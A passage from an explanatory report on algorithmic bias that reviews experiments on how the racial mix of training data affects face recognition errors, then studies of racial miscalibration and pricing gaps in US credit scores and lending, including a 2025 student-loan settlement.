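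Accuracy in such a search measures how often a model agrees with the label, which in Hays and colleagues' mortgage data records whether the lender issued the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. Two models with the same accuracy therefore match past lending decisions equally well, and the one with the smaller gap might make safer or riskier loans. If past lenders were prejudiced, requiring a minimum accuracy could lead a firm to discard the models that departed furthest from that prejudice.

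## Experiments that change who is in a face recognition training set

Face recognition allows a more direct experiment than lending or admission, where researchers usually have to simulate the errors in biased data. The identity labels are mostly correct, so a researcher can train the same network on different groups of people and measure how well it recognises each group.

### How a network learns to compare faces

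A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, typically 512, called an embedding. Developers scale every embedding to the same length, so each one is a point on a sphere in many dimensions. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

During training, the network practises naming the people in the training set. Each of them has a centre on the sphere, and the loss compares a picture's distance from its own centre with its distance from all the others. For a picture of person *y*, a widely used loss called ArcFace is

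−ln [ *e*<sup>*s* cos(θ<sub>*y*</sub> + *m*)</sup> / ( *e*<sup>*s* cos(θ<sub>*y*</sub> + *m*)</sup> + Σ *e*<sup>*s* cos θ<sub>*c*</sub></sup> ) ],

where θ<sub>*y*</sub> is the angle between the picture and its own centre, the sum runs over the angles θ<sub>*c*</sub> to everyone else's centres, *s* is a fixed scale and *m* is a margin. Reducing this loss pulls pictures of one person together and pushes different people apart.

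The margin is meant to make the training task harder. Common values are *s* = 64 and *m* = 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. Suppose a picture is 40° from its own centre and 60° from the only other centre nearby. Without a margin, the loss is practically zero, and training would leave the picture where it is. The margin increases the 40° to 68.6° when the loss is calculated, which raises the loss to about 8.7, so training continues to separate the two people.

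After training, the developer discards the centres and keeps the network, which can produce an embedding for anyone. Developers usually set the match threshold to give a low false match rate, such as one in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

### Why a group can end up crowded together

The loss depends only on how well the network separates people in the training set, so the network may not learn to separate anyone else. Suppose one facial measurement varies widely in group A and hardly at all in group B, while a second measurement does the reverse. A network trained only on A can get a low loss from the first measurement alone. Everyone in B then gets nearly the same embedding, and two strangers from B can get a similarity score as high as two pictures of one person. Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012), in *Face Recognition Performance*, describe how a system trained mostly on White faces may discard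 information that distinguishes Black faces.

Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, measured the crowding. They trained a network with ArcFace on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of photographs from the web, and calculated each person's average embedding. They then found the angle to the nearest other person of the same group in Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a test collection with equal numbers of photograph pairs from four broad groups:

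| Average angle | Caucasian | Indian | African | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a person to the nearest other person | 65.8° | 59.7° | 58.5° | 56.5° |
| From a picture to that person's average | 36.2° | 34.9° | 36.2° | 36.2° |

Pictures of the same person were about equally scattered in every group, but pictures of different people were closer together in the three non-Caucasian groups. A single threshold would therefore produce more false matches in those groups. Wang and Deng report that East Asia and India supply only 8% of commonly used training data, although 44% of the world's population lives there. Underrepresentation in training data could explain the difference, but this isn't proven, because these groups' faces or photographs might be harder to separate for some other reason.

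### Leaving a group out

Klare and colleagues ran an early test with police photographs from Pinellas County, Florida. They trained separate versions of a pre-deep-learning method, each on up to 8,000 people from a single group, with two pictures per person. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly matched one in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people, then measured the share of true matches it accepted. For Black people, training on only Black faces gave a rate about 5% higher than training on only White or only Hispanic faces. Training only on a person's own group raised the rate by nearly 2% for Black people and 1.5% for White people, compared with training equally on all three groups.

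Black people still had a lower recognition rate than White people under equal training. Two other methods, which involved no training, also did worse on Black people, women and people under 30. Klare and colleagues inferred that some groups are inherently harder to recognise. The comparison shows that training cannot be the only cause, but lighting and picture quality also affect untrained methods, so the results don't show whether the difficulty comes from the faces or the photographs.

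In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) applied the same idea to modern networks. They used BUPT-BalancedFace, which has about 1.25 million photographs and 7,000 people in each of the four groups, and trained a separate network on each possible combination of groups. The table gives the percentage of RFW pairs that each network correctly classified as the same person or different people. Guessing would score 50%.

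| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.9 | 94.4 | 97.0 | 95.5 |
| No African faces | **83.1** | 93.3 | 96.0 | 94.2 |
| No Asian faces | 93.8 | **85.6** | 96.3 | 94.5 |
| No Caucasian faces | 93.6 | 93.9 | **92.1** | 94.7 |
| No Indian faces | 94.2 | 94.7 | 96.6 | **92.1** |

Leaving a group out of the training set lowered accuracy on that group's faces by between 3 and 12 percentage points. Each omission also removed a quarter of the data, but accuracy on the remaining groups fell by at most 1.3 points, so the smaller amount of data explains little of the drop. The effect was largest for African faces, on which errors more than tripled. Kolla and Savadamuthu attribute this partly to the low similarity between African faces and those of the other three groups, which means a network learns less about African faces from the others.

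These figures understate the harm in practice, because they were calculated using the best threshold for each group. With a single threshold, the network trained without African faces classified 86.6% of all pairs correctly, compared with an average of 91.7% with separate thresholds. Training on all four groups also made a single threshold workable, with 95.1% of pairs classified correctly, compared with an average of 95.4% with separate thresholds.

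Kolla and Savadamuthu trained another network on MS1MV3, which has about 5 million photographs, 76% of them of Caucasian people and 2.6% of Indian people. It was more accurate for every group than the network trained on equal numbers from each group, including Indian people (97.3% against 95.5%). But the group with the most errors had 3.7 times as many as the group with the fewest, compared with 1.9 times for the network trained on equal numbers. A developer choosing between these two collections would have to decide whether fewer errors for every group matter more than a smaller ratio between groups.

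### Equal numbers and other mixes

Few commercial training sets are likely to omit a group entirely, so proportions matter more in practice. Wang and Deng built four training sets of 12,000 people, raising the Caucasian share from 40% to 70% across the sets and dividing the rest equally between the other groups. Accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.7% on Caucasian faces and fell from 84.2% to 83.0% on African faces. These changes are small for such a large shift in proportions, and at the 40% share accuracy was already 5.5 points higher on Caucasian faces than on African faces.

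Another experiment compared BUPT-GlobalFace, whose racial mix roughly follows the world's population, with BUPT-BalancedFace, which has equal numbers of people from each racial group. With ArcFace, the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest was 2.33 after training on GlobalFace and 1.65 after training on BalancedFace. The ratio was lower mainly because Caucasian accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.2%, while African accuracy barely changed, from 93.9% to 94.0%. GlobalFace is also larger, with 38,000 people instead of 28,000, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of balance from that of size.

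In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) drew 89 training sets of equal size from BUPT-BalancedFace, each with a different racial mix of 5,000 people and 18 pictures per person. They measured bias as the variance in accuracy across the four racial groups.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
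|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 60% African, the rest equal | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
| 100% African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

Training only on African faces gave a lower variance and a higher average than training on equal numbers from each group. This is good evidence that equal numbers do not always give the most equal results. The mix in the last row was less accurate for every group than equal numbers were, which shows the risk of using variance as the goal.

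Small differences in results between mixes mean little in these experiments. In one case, replacing 83 African people out of 5,000 with 83 Asian people raised the variance from 8.2 to 11.9. All the networks were also weak by current standards, with an average accuracy of around 75%, while Kolla and Savadamuthu reached 95%.

The two studies disagree about Asian faces. Gwilliam and colleagues found that networks trained only on Caucasian faces or only on African faces recognised Asian people better than a network trained only on Asian faces (76.4% and 75.0%, against 71.8%). Kolla and Savadamuthu used the same collections and found the opposite, with 89.2% after training on Asian faces and less than 79% after training on any other single group. The framing of the pictures is a likely reason. Gwilliam and colleagues report that Asian and Indian faces filled much more of the frame in the training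 photographs than in the test photographs, and they mention this as a possible source of the differences in their results. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned the faces in both collections. If framing is the reason, the earlier result is weak evidence about the value of Asian training data.

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways to add the same number of pictures to a training set. In all but one comparison, adding pictures of people already in the set helped more than adding pictures of new people. The number of people from a group is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of how well a training set represents that group.

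### Differences within a category

Balancing a training set by including the same number of people from each group assumes that every person in a group contributes equally. Neto, Damer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025). They trained a classifier to predict the group label of each photograph and used its confidence to measure how typical the photograph was of that group. They then removed half of one group from BUPT-BalancedFace, keeping either the most typical people, the least typical people or a random half.

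The choice of half affected accuracy most for African faces. Their accuracy was 92.8% with the most typical half, 91.9% with a random half and 90.0% with the least typical half, compared with 93.4% with everyone. For Indian faces, accuracy was 0.9 points higher with the most typical half than with the least typical. For Asian and Caucasian faces, the choice made almost no difference.

Neto and colleagues used these scores to choose whom to remove from the whole collection. One of their methods adds up the scores of each person's pictures, then repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average score. Removing 3,500 of the 28,000 people this way left average accuracy unchanged at 94.8% and lowered the ratio of highest to lowest error rates from 1.99 to 1.58. Removing 3,500 people at random gave an average accuracy of 94.4% and a ratio of 1.84.

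The method lost its advantage in fairness when half the people were removed. Its ratio was 1.77, worse than the 1.62 from random removal, although it was more accurate. It also tends to keep people with many pictures, so part of its accuracy may come from keeping more data. A second method did not use the number of pictures and brought the ratio down to 1.16 at half size. Compared with random removal, it raised accuracy by about 1 point on African faces and 1.1 points on Asian faces, but lowered it by 1.8 points on Caucasian faces.

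A typicality score measures how easily software can sort a photograph into one of four crude categories, so a low score may mean only that the label is wrong. Neto and colleagues tested this by correcting the labels first, and most of the improvement remained. Their results support the narrower conclusion that a collection with equal numbers from each group can still represent some groups better than others.

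### The rare high scores that cause false matches

A false match happens only when two strangers have an unusually high similarity score, so two groups can have the same average score for strangers but very different false match rates. Suppose strangers' scores are normally distributed around 0 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in group A and 0.11 in group B. At a threshold of 0.4, about 32 in a million pairs of strangers match in A and 138 in B, over four times as many.

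Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, argue that balancing a training set can improve the average scores but does not deal with this upper tail. Their method, DeSCon, keeps ArcFace and adds a loss that compares photographs directly instead of comparing them with centres. For a photograph *a* and another photograph *p* of the same person, the extra loss is

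−ln [ *e*<sup>*s* cos(*a*, *p*)</sup> / Σ *e*<sup>*s* cos(*a*, *x*)</sup> ],

where *x* runs over the other photographs of that person and a selection of strangers. In the version called DeSCon-Hard, the strangers are the ten most similar people-pictures from the same demographic group among the 256 photographs that the network is processing at that moment. The exponential makes close lookalikes dominate. With *s* = 64, a stranger with a similarity of 0.5 counts about 360,000 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.3, so training concentrates on the pairs most likely to become false matches. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

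Linghu and colleagues also object to the usual practice of giving each group its own threshold in tests, since real systems apply one to everyone. They used a common threshold and measured inequality in false match rates with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if one group has all the false matches. The table compares ArcFace with DeSCon-Hard on two test collections, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) and VGGFace2:

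| Training data | Network | Test | ArcFace | DeSCon-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Smaller | BFW | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Equal numbers | Smaller | VGGFace2 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Equal numbers | Larger | BFW | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Equal numbers | Larger | VGGFace2 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| World population mix | Smaller | BFW | 0.82 | 0.66 |

DeSCon-Hard reduced inequality in every row, and the share of true matches it accepted stayed the same or rose slightly. But only one reduction was large, and considerable inequality remained in every row. An older method, MixFairFace, reached 0.64 in the last row's setting, slightly better than DeSCon-Hard, but it accepted slightly fewer true matches.

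The results on RFW are much weaker evidence. DeSCon-Hard lowered the coefficient there from 0.64 to 0.58 with the smaller network. The published values for that test move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if there were only 11 false matches in total. Moving one false match from the worst group to the next would account for the whole improvement. Measuring rare errors takes far more pairs of photos of different people than measuring overall accuracy does.

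### Lighting, hair and image quality

Groups can differ in how cameras record them as well as in how often they appear in training data. To test the effect of image quality, Wang and Deng added blur and random noise to the RFW photographs, using networks trained on equal numbers from each group. As the pictures got worse, accuracy fell for both African and Caucasian people and the gap between them widened. Poor cameras can therefore increase a disparity, but the gap was also present in the original pictures.

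Differences in photograph quality do not easily explain that original gap. When Kolla and Savadamuthu scored the photographs with an automatic quality measure, African faces had the highest average score in both the training and test collections, yet the network trained on equal numbers recognised them less accurately than Caucasian faces. Asian faces had the lowest average score, so quality may be part of the reason for their errors. Kolla and Savadamuthu caution that the quality measure is itself a trained model and could be biased. In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019), restricting a test to photographs that met the international passport standard improved accuracy for both African American and Caucasian faces with all four algorithms, but an improvement for both groups does not necessarily close the gap between them.

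Lighting affects face recognition because an underexposed or overexposed photo shows a face in less detail. Two strangers can look more alike if both their photos are too dark, and a camera setting chosen for light skin will underexpose dark skin more often. Kolla and Savadamuthu cite experiments by Kortylewski and colleagues, who generated artificial faces to control lighting and pose exactly. Networks trained on a narrow range of either did much worse on pictures outside that range. Kolla and Savadamuthu also cite work by Krishnapriya and colleagues, who found more false matches among African American people but no clear evidence that darker skin was itself the cause. If exposure is part of the problem, adjusting the light for each person would help without any retraining.

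Hair is more relevant to the gap between men and women. Women's hairstyles more often cover part of the face, which leaves the system less to compare. When researchers selected test pictures with equal amounts of visible face, women no longer had a higher rate of missed matches than men. But hair does not explain women's higher false match rate, since pictures of two different women also tend to be more alike than pictures of two different men. Make-up seems to matter little, if at all. The share of women in the training set did not explain the gap in Klare and colleagues' experiment, since training only on women was no better for women than training on both sexes.

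Sex also complicates comparisons between racial groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu estimate that women make up 1.6% of the African part of RFW, compared with 26% to 32% of the other parts. If women are harder to recognise, African faces seem easier to recognise in RFW than they would with a normal share of women, and experiments that use it probably understate the racial gap.

### How much of the gap the training mix explains

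Three of the experiments allow a rough estimate, based on the difference between Caucasian and African accuracy on RFW:

| Change to the training data | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding African faces where there were none (Kolla and Savadamuthu) | 13.0 points | 2.1 points | 84% |
| From 70% to 40% Caucasian (Wang and Deng) | 7.7 points | 5.5 points | 29% |
| From the world population mix to equal numbers (Wang and Deng) | 3.5 points | 2.2 points | 37% |

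Leaving a group out of the training data entirely can thus produce most of a gap. When the training set was skewed but included every group, making the numbers more equal removed about a third of the gap. The evidence on false matches is less consistent. In Linghu and colleagues' tests of ordinary ArcFace, training on equal numbers from each group instead of the world population mix cut the Gini coefficient for false matches from 0.82 to 0.44 on BFW, but left it unchanged on RFW, a test with very few false matches.

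The gap that remains after balancing depends partly on how the network is trained. Wang and Deng trained networks on the same balanced photographs but let a program choose a larger margin for each non-Caucasian group whose members were crowded together. When the Caucasian margin was zero, the ratio of highest to lowest error rates fell from 1.51 to 1.08. Part of that drop came from keeping Caucasian accuracy at 94.3%, about 2 points below ArcFace's. When Caucasian faces kept the normal ArcFace margin, the ratio fell only from 1.65 to 1.42, but African accuracy rose by a point and Caucasian accuracy did not fall.

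Nearly all the modern evidence comes from the BUPT training collections and RFW, which the same research group assembled, so counting the experiments overstates how much independent evidence there is. The photographs are mostly of celebrities, and the relative importance of the causes of bias could be different for a police force that searches low-quality camera footage.

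## Studies of real loans and credit scores

Studies of real credit compare what a score or a lender predicted with what borrowers later did, because researchers can't rerun a country's lending with different records the way they can retrain a face recognition network on a different mix of people. These studies cover actual people and prices, but researchers have to work around two gaps in the data. Nobody knows how refused applicants would have behaved if they had been given loans, and US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask about race unless the loan is a mortgage.

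### Credit scores matched to census records

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, largely closed the second gap. They linked a major credit bureau's files to census and tax records for over 25 million people, most of whom had stated their own race on a census form. The files include VantageScore 4.0, a widely used credit score that runs from 300 to 850. It predicts whether somebody will fall at least 90 days behind on any account in the next two years, which lenders call a serious delinquency. The score is blind because credit bureaus may not use race, income, address or age to calculate it.

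| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in 2020 | 719 | 621 | 670 | 746 |
| Seriously delinquent in the four years before age 30 | 36% | 73% | 50% | 20% |
| Score of 650, then seriously delinquent within four years | 47% | 61% | 52% | 39% |

The last row, which covers people aged 35 to 42, shows that the score is not calibrated across racial groups. A Black person with a score of 650 was about 30% more likely to fall behind than a White person with the same score, so the score understates the risk of Black borrowers. It overstates the risk of Asian borrowers. The score is also miscalibrated by social class. At a score of 650, 54% of people from the poorest fifth of families fell behind, compared with 43% from the richest fifth. Bakker and colleagues estimate that including the predictive information in race would widen the gap between Black and White average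 scores from 100 points to about 130.

Balance, which compares people who had the same outcome, shows a gap in the opposite direction. Among people with no serious delinquency between 2016 and 2020, White people had started with an average score of 735 and Black people with an average of 660. Among those with a serious delinquency, the averages were 591 and 552. A Black borrower who paid every bill on time therefore probably faced worse loan terms than a White borrower who did the same. Both findings are correct, and when base rates differ this much, no realistic score could avoid both gaps. Adding race to the score would close the first gap but widen the gap in balance.

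Bakker and colleagues made their own predictions from the same credit files and found much the same pattern, so the cause is probably what the files record rather than one company's formula. The miscalibration is largest for people in their early to mid twenties, who have had little time to build a credit history.

### How ZIP codes hid the miscalibration

In 2022 VantageScore Solutions reported that its credit score was not biased against any race. The company did not know individuals' races, so it used the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code. Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result with the company's method, then showed that it was mainly due to using ZIP codes in place of individuals' races.

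For example, suppose two ZIP codes have equal numbers of people who score 650. One is 70% Black, the other is 10% Black, and the rest of each is White. If 61% of the Black residents and 47% of the White residents fall behind, the overall rates are 56.8% in the first ZIP code and 48.4% in the second. A researcher who knows only these rates, and weights them by each area's racial shares, will estimate 55.8% for Black people and 50.5% for White people. The estimated gap is about 5 points instead of the real 14, because the estimate for each group includes many members of the other.

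ZIP codes can nevertheless give good estimates of each group's median score. In areas where one group makes up more than 60% of residents, the median score was 602 in Black areas and 737 in White ones, close to the true medians of 604 and 743 for Black and White individuals. This is probably because neighbours of different races share many of the circumstances that affect their scores. ZIP codes may still give the wrong answer about calibration, because comparing people with equal scores removes much of what neighbours share and leaves the differences between them that a ZIP code cannot detect.

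In an older study, the Federal Reserve examined about 200,000 credit reports from 2003, using some individual-level data on race, and also found that Black people had more delinquencies than White people with the same score.

### Where the delinquencies come from

Missing credit files explain little of the gap in scores between Black and White people. By age 30, 94% of Black people have a file, slightly more than the population as a whole, and they have opened about 10 accounts on average, compared with 11 for White people. Bakker and colleagues reweighted the Black people in their data to match White people on one characteristic after another, and measured how much the gap shrank at each step. Matching how often relatives had added them to a credit card removed 12% of the gap. Matching the age and type of their first account made almost no further difference. Matching late payments removed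 another 65% of the gap.

Most of these early delinquencies are not on loans. The most common are unpaid phone, electricity, gas and television bills that have gone to debt collectors, with average balances of about $984, followed by medical bills. The selective labels problem is smaller for a phone bill than for a mortgage, because nearly everybody has a phone bill and its terms are fairly standard. Lenders' past choices about whom to approve therefore cannot account for most of the difference.

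Income explains only about 15% of the 37-point gap in delinquency between Black and White people. In their twenties, the two groups are about 16 percentiles apart in income, and each higher percentile is associated with a delinquency rate 0.35 percentage points lower, so income accounts for 16 × 0.35 = 5.6 points of the gap. Allowing for unstable incomes raises the share to at most 19%, and adding wealth raises it to at most 33%. Even these figures are probably too high, because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that help them pay their bills, and this method attributes some of the effect of those advantages to income. A similar gap remained among people who earned more than $300,000 every year.

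Parents' credit scores alone explain about a third of the gap. To separate the effect of childhood surroundings from the effect of family, Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved to the same kind of place at different ages. The longer children had lived in a county where people paid on time, the less often they fell behind on payments as adults, and this accounted for at least half of the differences between hometowns. The evidence that the same process produces the racial gap is only suggestive. Knowledge of interest and inflation did not explain the gap.

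These results fit what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias, in which accurate data record unequal circumstances, but they don't rule out the other kinds. A credit file shows only the debts that somebody reported, so if companies were quicker to send Black customers' bills to collectors, the records would exaggerate the gap. A low score can also cause later delinquency by making credit more expensive. Bakker and colleagues leave measuring that effect to future research.

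### Profits on 80,000 online loans

A credit score is only one input to a lending decision. Lenders may use other information that corrects the score's errors, or they may add discrimination of their own. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines the decisions themselves, using 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software approved and priced every loan without human involvement. The platform gave the researchers all the features its model used, which outside auditors rarely see.

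Their test goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Higher profits from one group suggest that the lender charged its members too much for the risk they posed. To measure profit, Coots and colleagues used the internal rate of return, which is the rate *r* that solves

amount lent = Σ *C*<sub>*t*</sub>/(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>,

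where *C*<sub>*t*</sub> is the money that borrowers pay back in period *t*.

Suppose a lender expects 8% of borrowers in each of two groups, A and B, to default on a one-year loan. It charges everyone 20% interest and recovers nothing from defaulters, so it expects a return of 0.92 × 1.20 − 1 = 10.4%. If 10% of group B default, the return from that group is 0.90 × 1.20 − 1 = 8%. A lender that knew the true risk would have charged group B about 22.7% to earn the same 10.4%, so the error gave B's borrowers a discount.

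Default rates can differ between groups even when the lender judges risk accurately, because of infra-marginality, so comparing them alone would not reveal discrimination. Comparing profits largely avoids this problem because riskier borrowers pay higher interest rates.

The table gives the actual returns and the changes that Coots and colleagues estimate would follow if the model received race and sex as features.

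| Borrowers | Return on loans | Change in approvals | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | +1 point | About the same |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | About the same |

On average, the platform gave Black borrowers and men relatively cheap loans for their risk and overcharged women. Among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. A blind model can make such errors whenever borrowers with the same file differ in risk between groups. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers trained a blind model on the same features. Their model underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated those by women.

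Adding race and sex made the researchers' model calibrated for every group but hardly improved its ability to rank borrowers by risk. The chance that it rated a random borrower who defaulted as riskier than a random borrower who repaid rose from 66.5% to 66.7%, which is within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at this common measure of accuracy would have concluded that race and sex were irrelevant.

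Coots and colleagues checked two other explanations for the profit gaps. The first was that a cautious lender might want higher profits from riskier borrowers. The platform did set higher profit targets for riskier borrowers, but its targets were higher for Black borrowers and men than for White borrowers and women, so caution should have produced the opposite pattern. The second was that Black borrowers and men might have been better at turning down expensive offers. The researchers used 125,345 later applications to estimate profits if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they asked for, and the gaps remained. This estimate is less reliable because it uses a simple regression to predict profits on loans that nobody took out.

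These data come from one platform, whose borrowers are not typical of everyone who needs credit. However, the racial error is in the same direction as in the census-linked study. Coots and colleagues also cite other work in which credit scores overestimated the risk of women who borrow at high interest rates. In the census-linked data, men and women have nearly identical average scores.

### What a profit test cannot see

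The test covers only people who received loans. If the platform had refused half of its Black applicants at random and priced loans to the rest correctly, its returns would have been the same for every group, and the test would not have detected the discrimination. Coots and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to prices.

Equal returns can also hide a stricter approval standard for one group. If a lender charges everyone according to risk but requires group B to be safer than group A, each loan can still earn the same return. Detecting such a policy requires information about the applicants whom a slightly more lenient lender would have accepted.

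*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studied those applicants at a British firm that made small, expensive loans. The firm assigned applicants to loan officers more or less at random, and some officers approved more people than others. The extra borrowers whom lenient officers accepted show how some of the applicants whom stricter officers rejected would have performed. Among immigrants and older people, these extra borrowers were unusually profitable in the long run, which means that the firm had held both groups to a higher standard. The bias disappeared when measured by short-term results, which the firm used to judge its officers. The officers seem to have been optimizing for the wrong target, as a model does when its label is a poor substitute for what the lender wants.

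*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compared US mortgage lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that do not consider race. Credit scores, debts and other recorded risks explained most of the racial gap in refusals, leaving a gap of about 1 to 2 percentage points. Risks that the researchers could not see explained at least some of the remaining gap. These results limit how much mortgage lenders could be openly discriminating, but personal loans could be different.

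Coots and colleagues also had to infer each borrower's race from surname and address, and sex from first name. As with ZIP codes, errors put some borrowers in the wrong group, so the true gaps in profit may be larger than the measured ones.

A cheap loan can also harm the borrower. Some Black applicants got a loan only because the model underestimated their risk, and research on delayed impact found that a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one the lender refused.

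### Higher prices for the same risk

Mortgages provide the clearest evidence that minority borrowers pay more. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used the fact that two government-backed companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many US mortgages against default. The companies charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. After paying the fee, the lender bears very little of the risk of default.

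Two borrowers with the same fee should therefore cost the lender about the same, but Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than others with the same fee. Bartlett and colleagues estimate that the higher rates cost minority borrowers, including those with federally insured mortgages, more than $450 million a year in total. Online lenders had similar gaps to traditional ones on mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so removing the loan officer did not eliminate the gaps. A lender may charge more in places with little competition, or to people who are less likely to compare offers. Courts have not accepted such market forces as a justification for racial gaps in loan terms.

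An interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price, because borrowers can pay an upfront fee for a lower rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, studied federally insured loans and found that differences in these fees offset the racial gaps in interest rates. Researchers therefore need data on fees as well as rates to tell whether minority borrowers pay more overall, and many studies lack data on fees.

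### Thin files and better algorithms

A credit score can be right on average for a group and still disadvantage many of its members. *How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examined thin files (short or sparse credit records), an example of the noisier features discussed in the theory section. A reliable borrower with a thin file looks much like an unreliable one, so a lender with a high threshold may reject both.

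Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were less precise for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, mainly because their credit files contained too little information. The scoring formula's poor fit to these groups, including its inability to use race, mattered much less. Using a model of the mortgage market, they estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in approval rates, though this estimate depends on assumptions about how lenders would respond.

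This is consistent with the finding that Black and White 30-year-olds have similar numbers of accounts. A lender may learn less about how somebody would handle a mortgage from ten accounts that include several unpaid phone bills and one small credit card than from ten that include a car loan and an older mortgage.

However, more information or a better algorithm doesn't always help a disadvantaged group. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on millions of US mortgages, first with a traditional regression and then with machine learning. Machine learning was more accurate, but it lowered the estimated risk for a smaller share of Black and Hispanic borrowers than of other borrowers.

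A more accurate model can help a larger share of White applicants than Black applicants, as an invented example shows. A simple model gives all 1,000 applicants a 10% risk of default. A more flexible one correctly separates them into 500 people with a 6% risk and 500 with a 14% risk. If the lower-risk half contains 460 of the 900 White applicants and 40 of the 100 Black applicants, predicted risk falls for 51% of White applicants but only 40% of Black applicants. The average predicted risk, which was 10% for both groups, becomes 9.9% for White applicants and 10.8% for Black applicants.

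Fuster and colleagues found that the gap widened mostly because machine learning can fit more complicated relationships between the permitted features and default, as in the example. Working out borrowers' race from their other features played a small part, so a ban on proxies would have prevented little of the widening.

### Why the studies reach different answers

| Study | Whom it covers | What it compares | Result for Black borrowers |
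|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Almost everyone with a credit file | Delinquency at the same score | Score understates their risk |
| Coots and colleagues | Borrowers from one online platform | Profit on loans | Slightly cheap loans for their risk |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Mortgage borrowers | Interest rates when the lender bears little risk | Higher rates |
| Blattner and Nelson | Mortgage applicants | How precise their scores are | Noisier scores, so more reliable people refused |
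| Fuster and colleagues | Mortgage borrowers | Predicted risk under two kinds of model | Less likely to gain from machine learning |

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing errors about risk with charges unrelated to risk. A lender can underestimate the average risk of Black borrowers and also add a mark-up for customers who don't shop around. The profit on a personal loan reflects both, and at the online platform the underestimate evidently had the larger effect. With a guaranteed mortgage, the guarantor covers most of the losses from defaults, so underestimating risk costs the lender little and mark-ups are easier to detect.

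The studies also cover different people. Blattner and Nelson found no miscalibration by race among mortgage applicants, which seems to conflict with the census-linked results. Bakker and colleagues suggest that mortgage companies use other information and screening that correct for the errors in the score. Mortgage applicants also have higher scores and smaller racial gaps than the general population.

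No single number from these studies can settle whether US lending is biased against Black borrowers. Bakker and colleagues warn that their findings do not rule out discrimination against disadvantaged groups, and they cite a large literature on racial gaps where loan officers have discretion. The strongest evidence is for miscalibrated scores, because it comes from data on millions of people with individual records of race. Evidence on refusals is the weakest, and almost none of it covers personal loans.

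### A college's default rate as an alleged proxy

In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. Earnest's automated underwriting model used the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. The attorney general alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in both approvals and loan terms, and that Earnest had failed to test its models for such effects. The attorney general also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and supervise its use of AI more closely.

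Two people with the same income and repayment history would get different scores under such a model if other students from one person's college had defaulted more often. Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend colleges with high default rates, so a college's default rate carries information about group membership. It may also predict repayment, in which case it resembles the distance between home and work in Barocas and Selbst's example of an accurate proxy, and the dispute is about how much extra accuracy justifies the burden. The case settled before any court could rule on this.

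The claim about default rates was based on disparate impact, so the attorney general did not have to show that Earnest meant to disadvantage anyone. Nine months later the federal government withdrew its support for such claims in most consumer lending.

### The 2026 US rule on disparate impact

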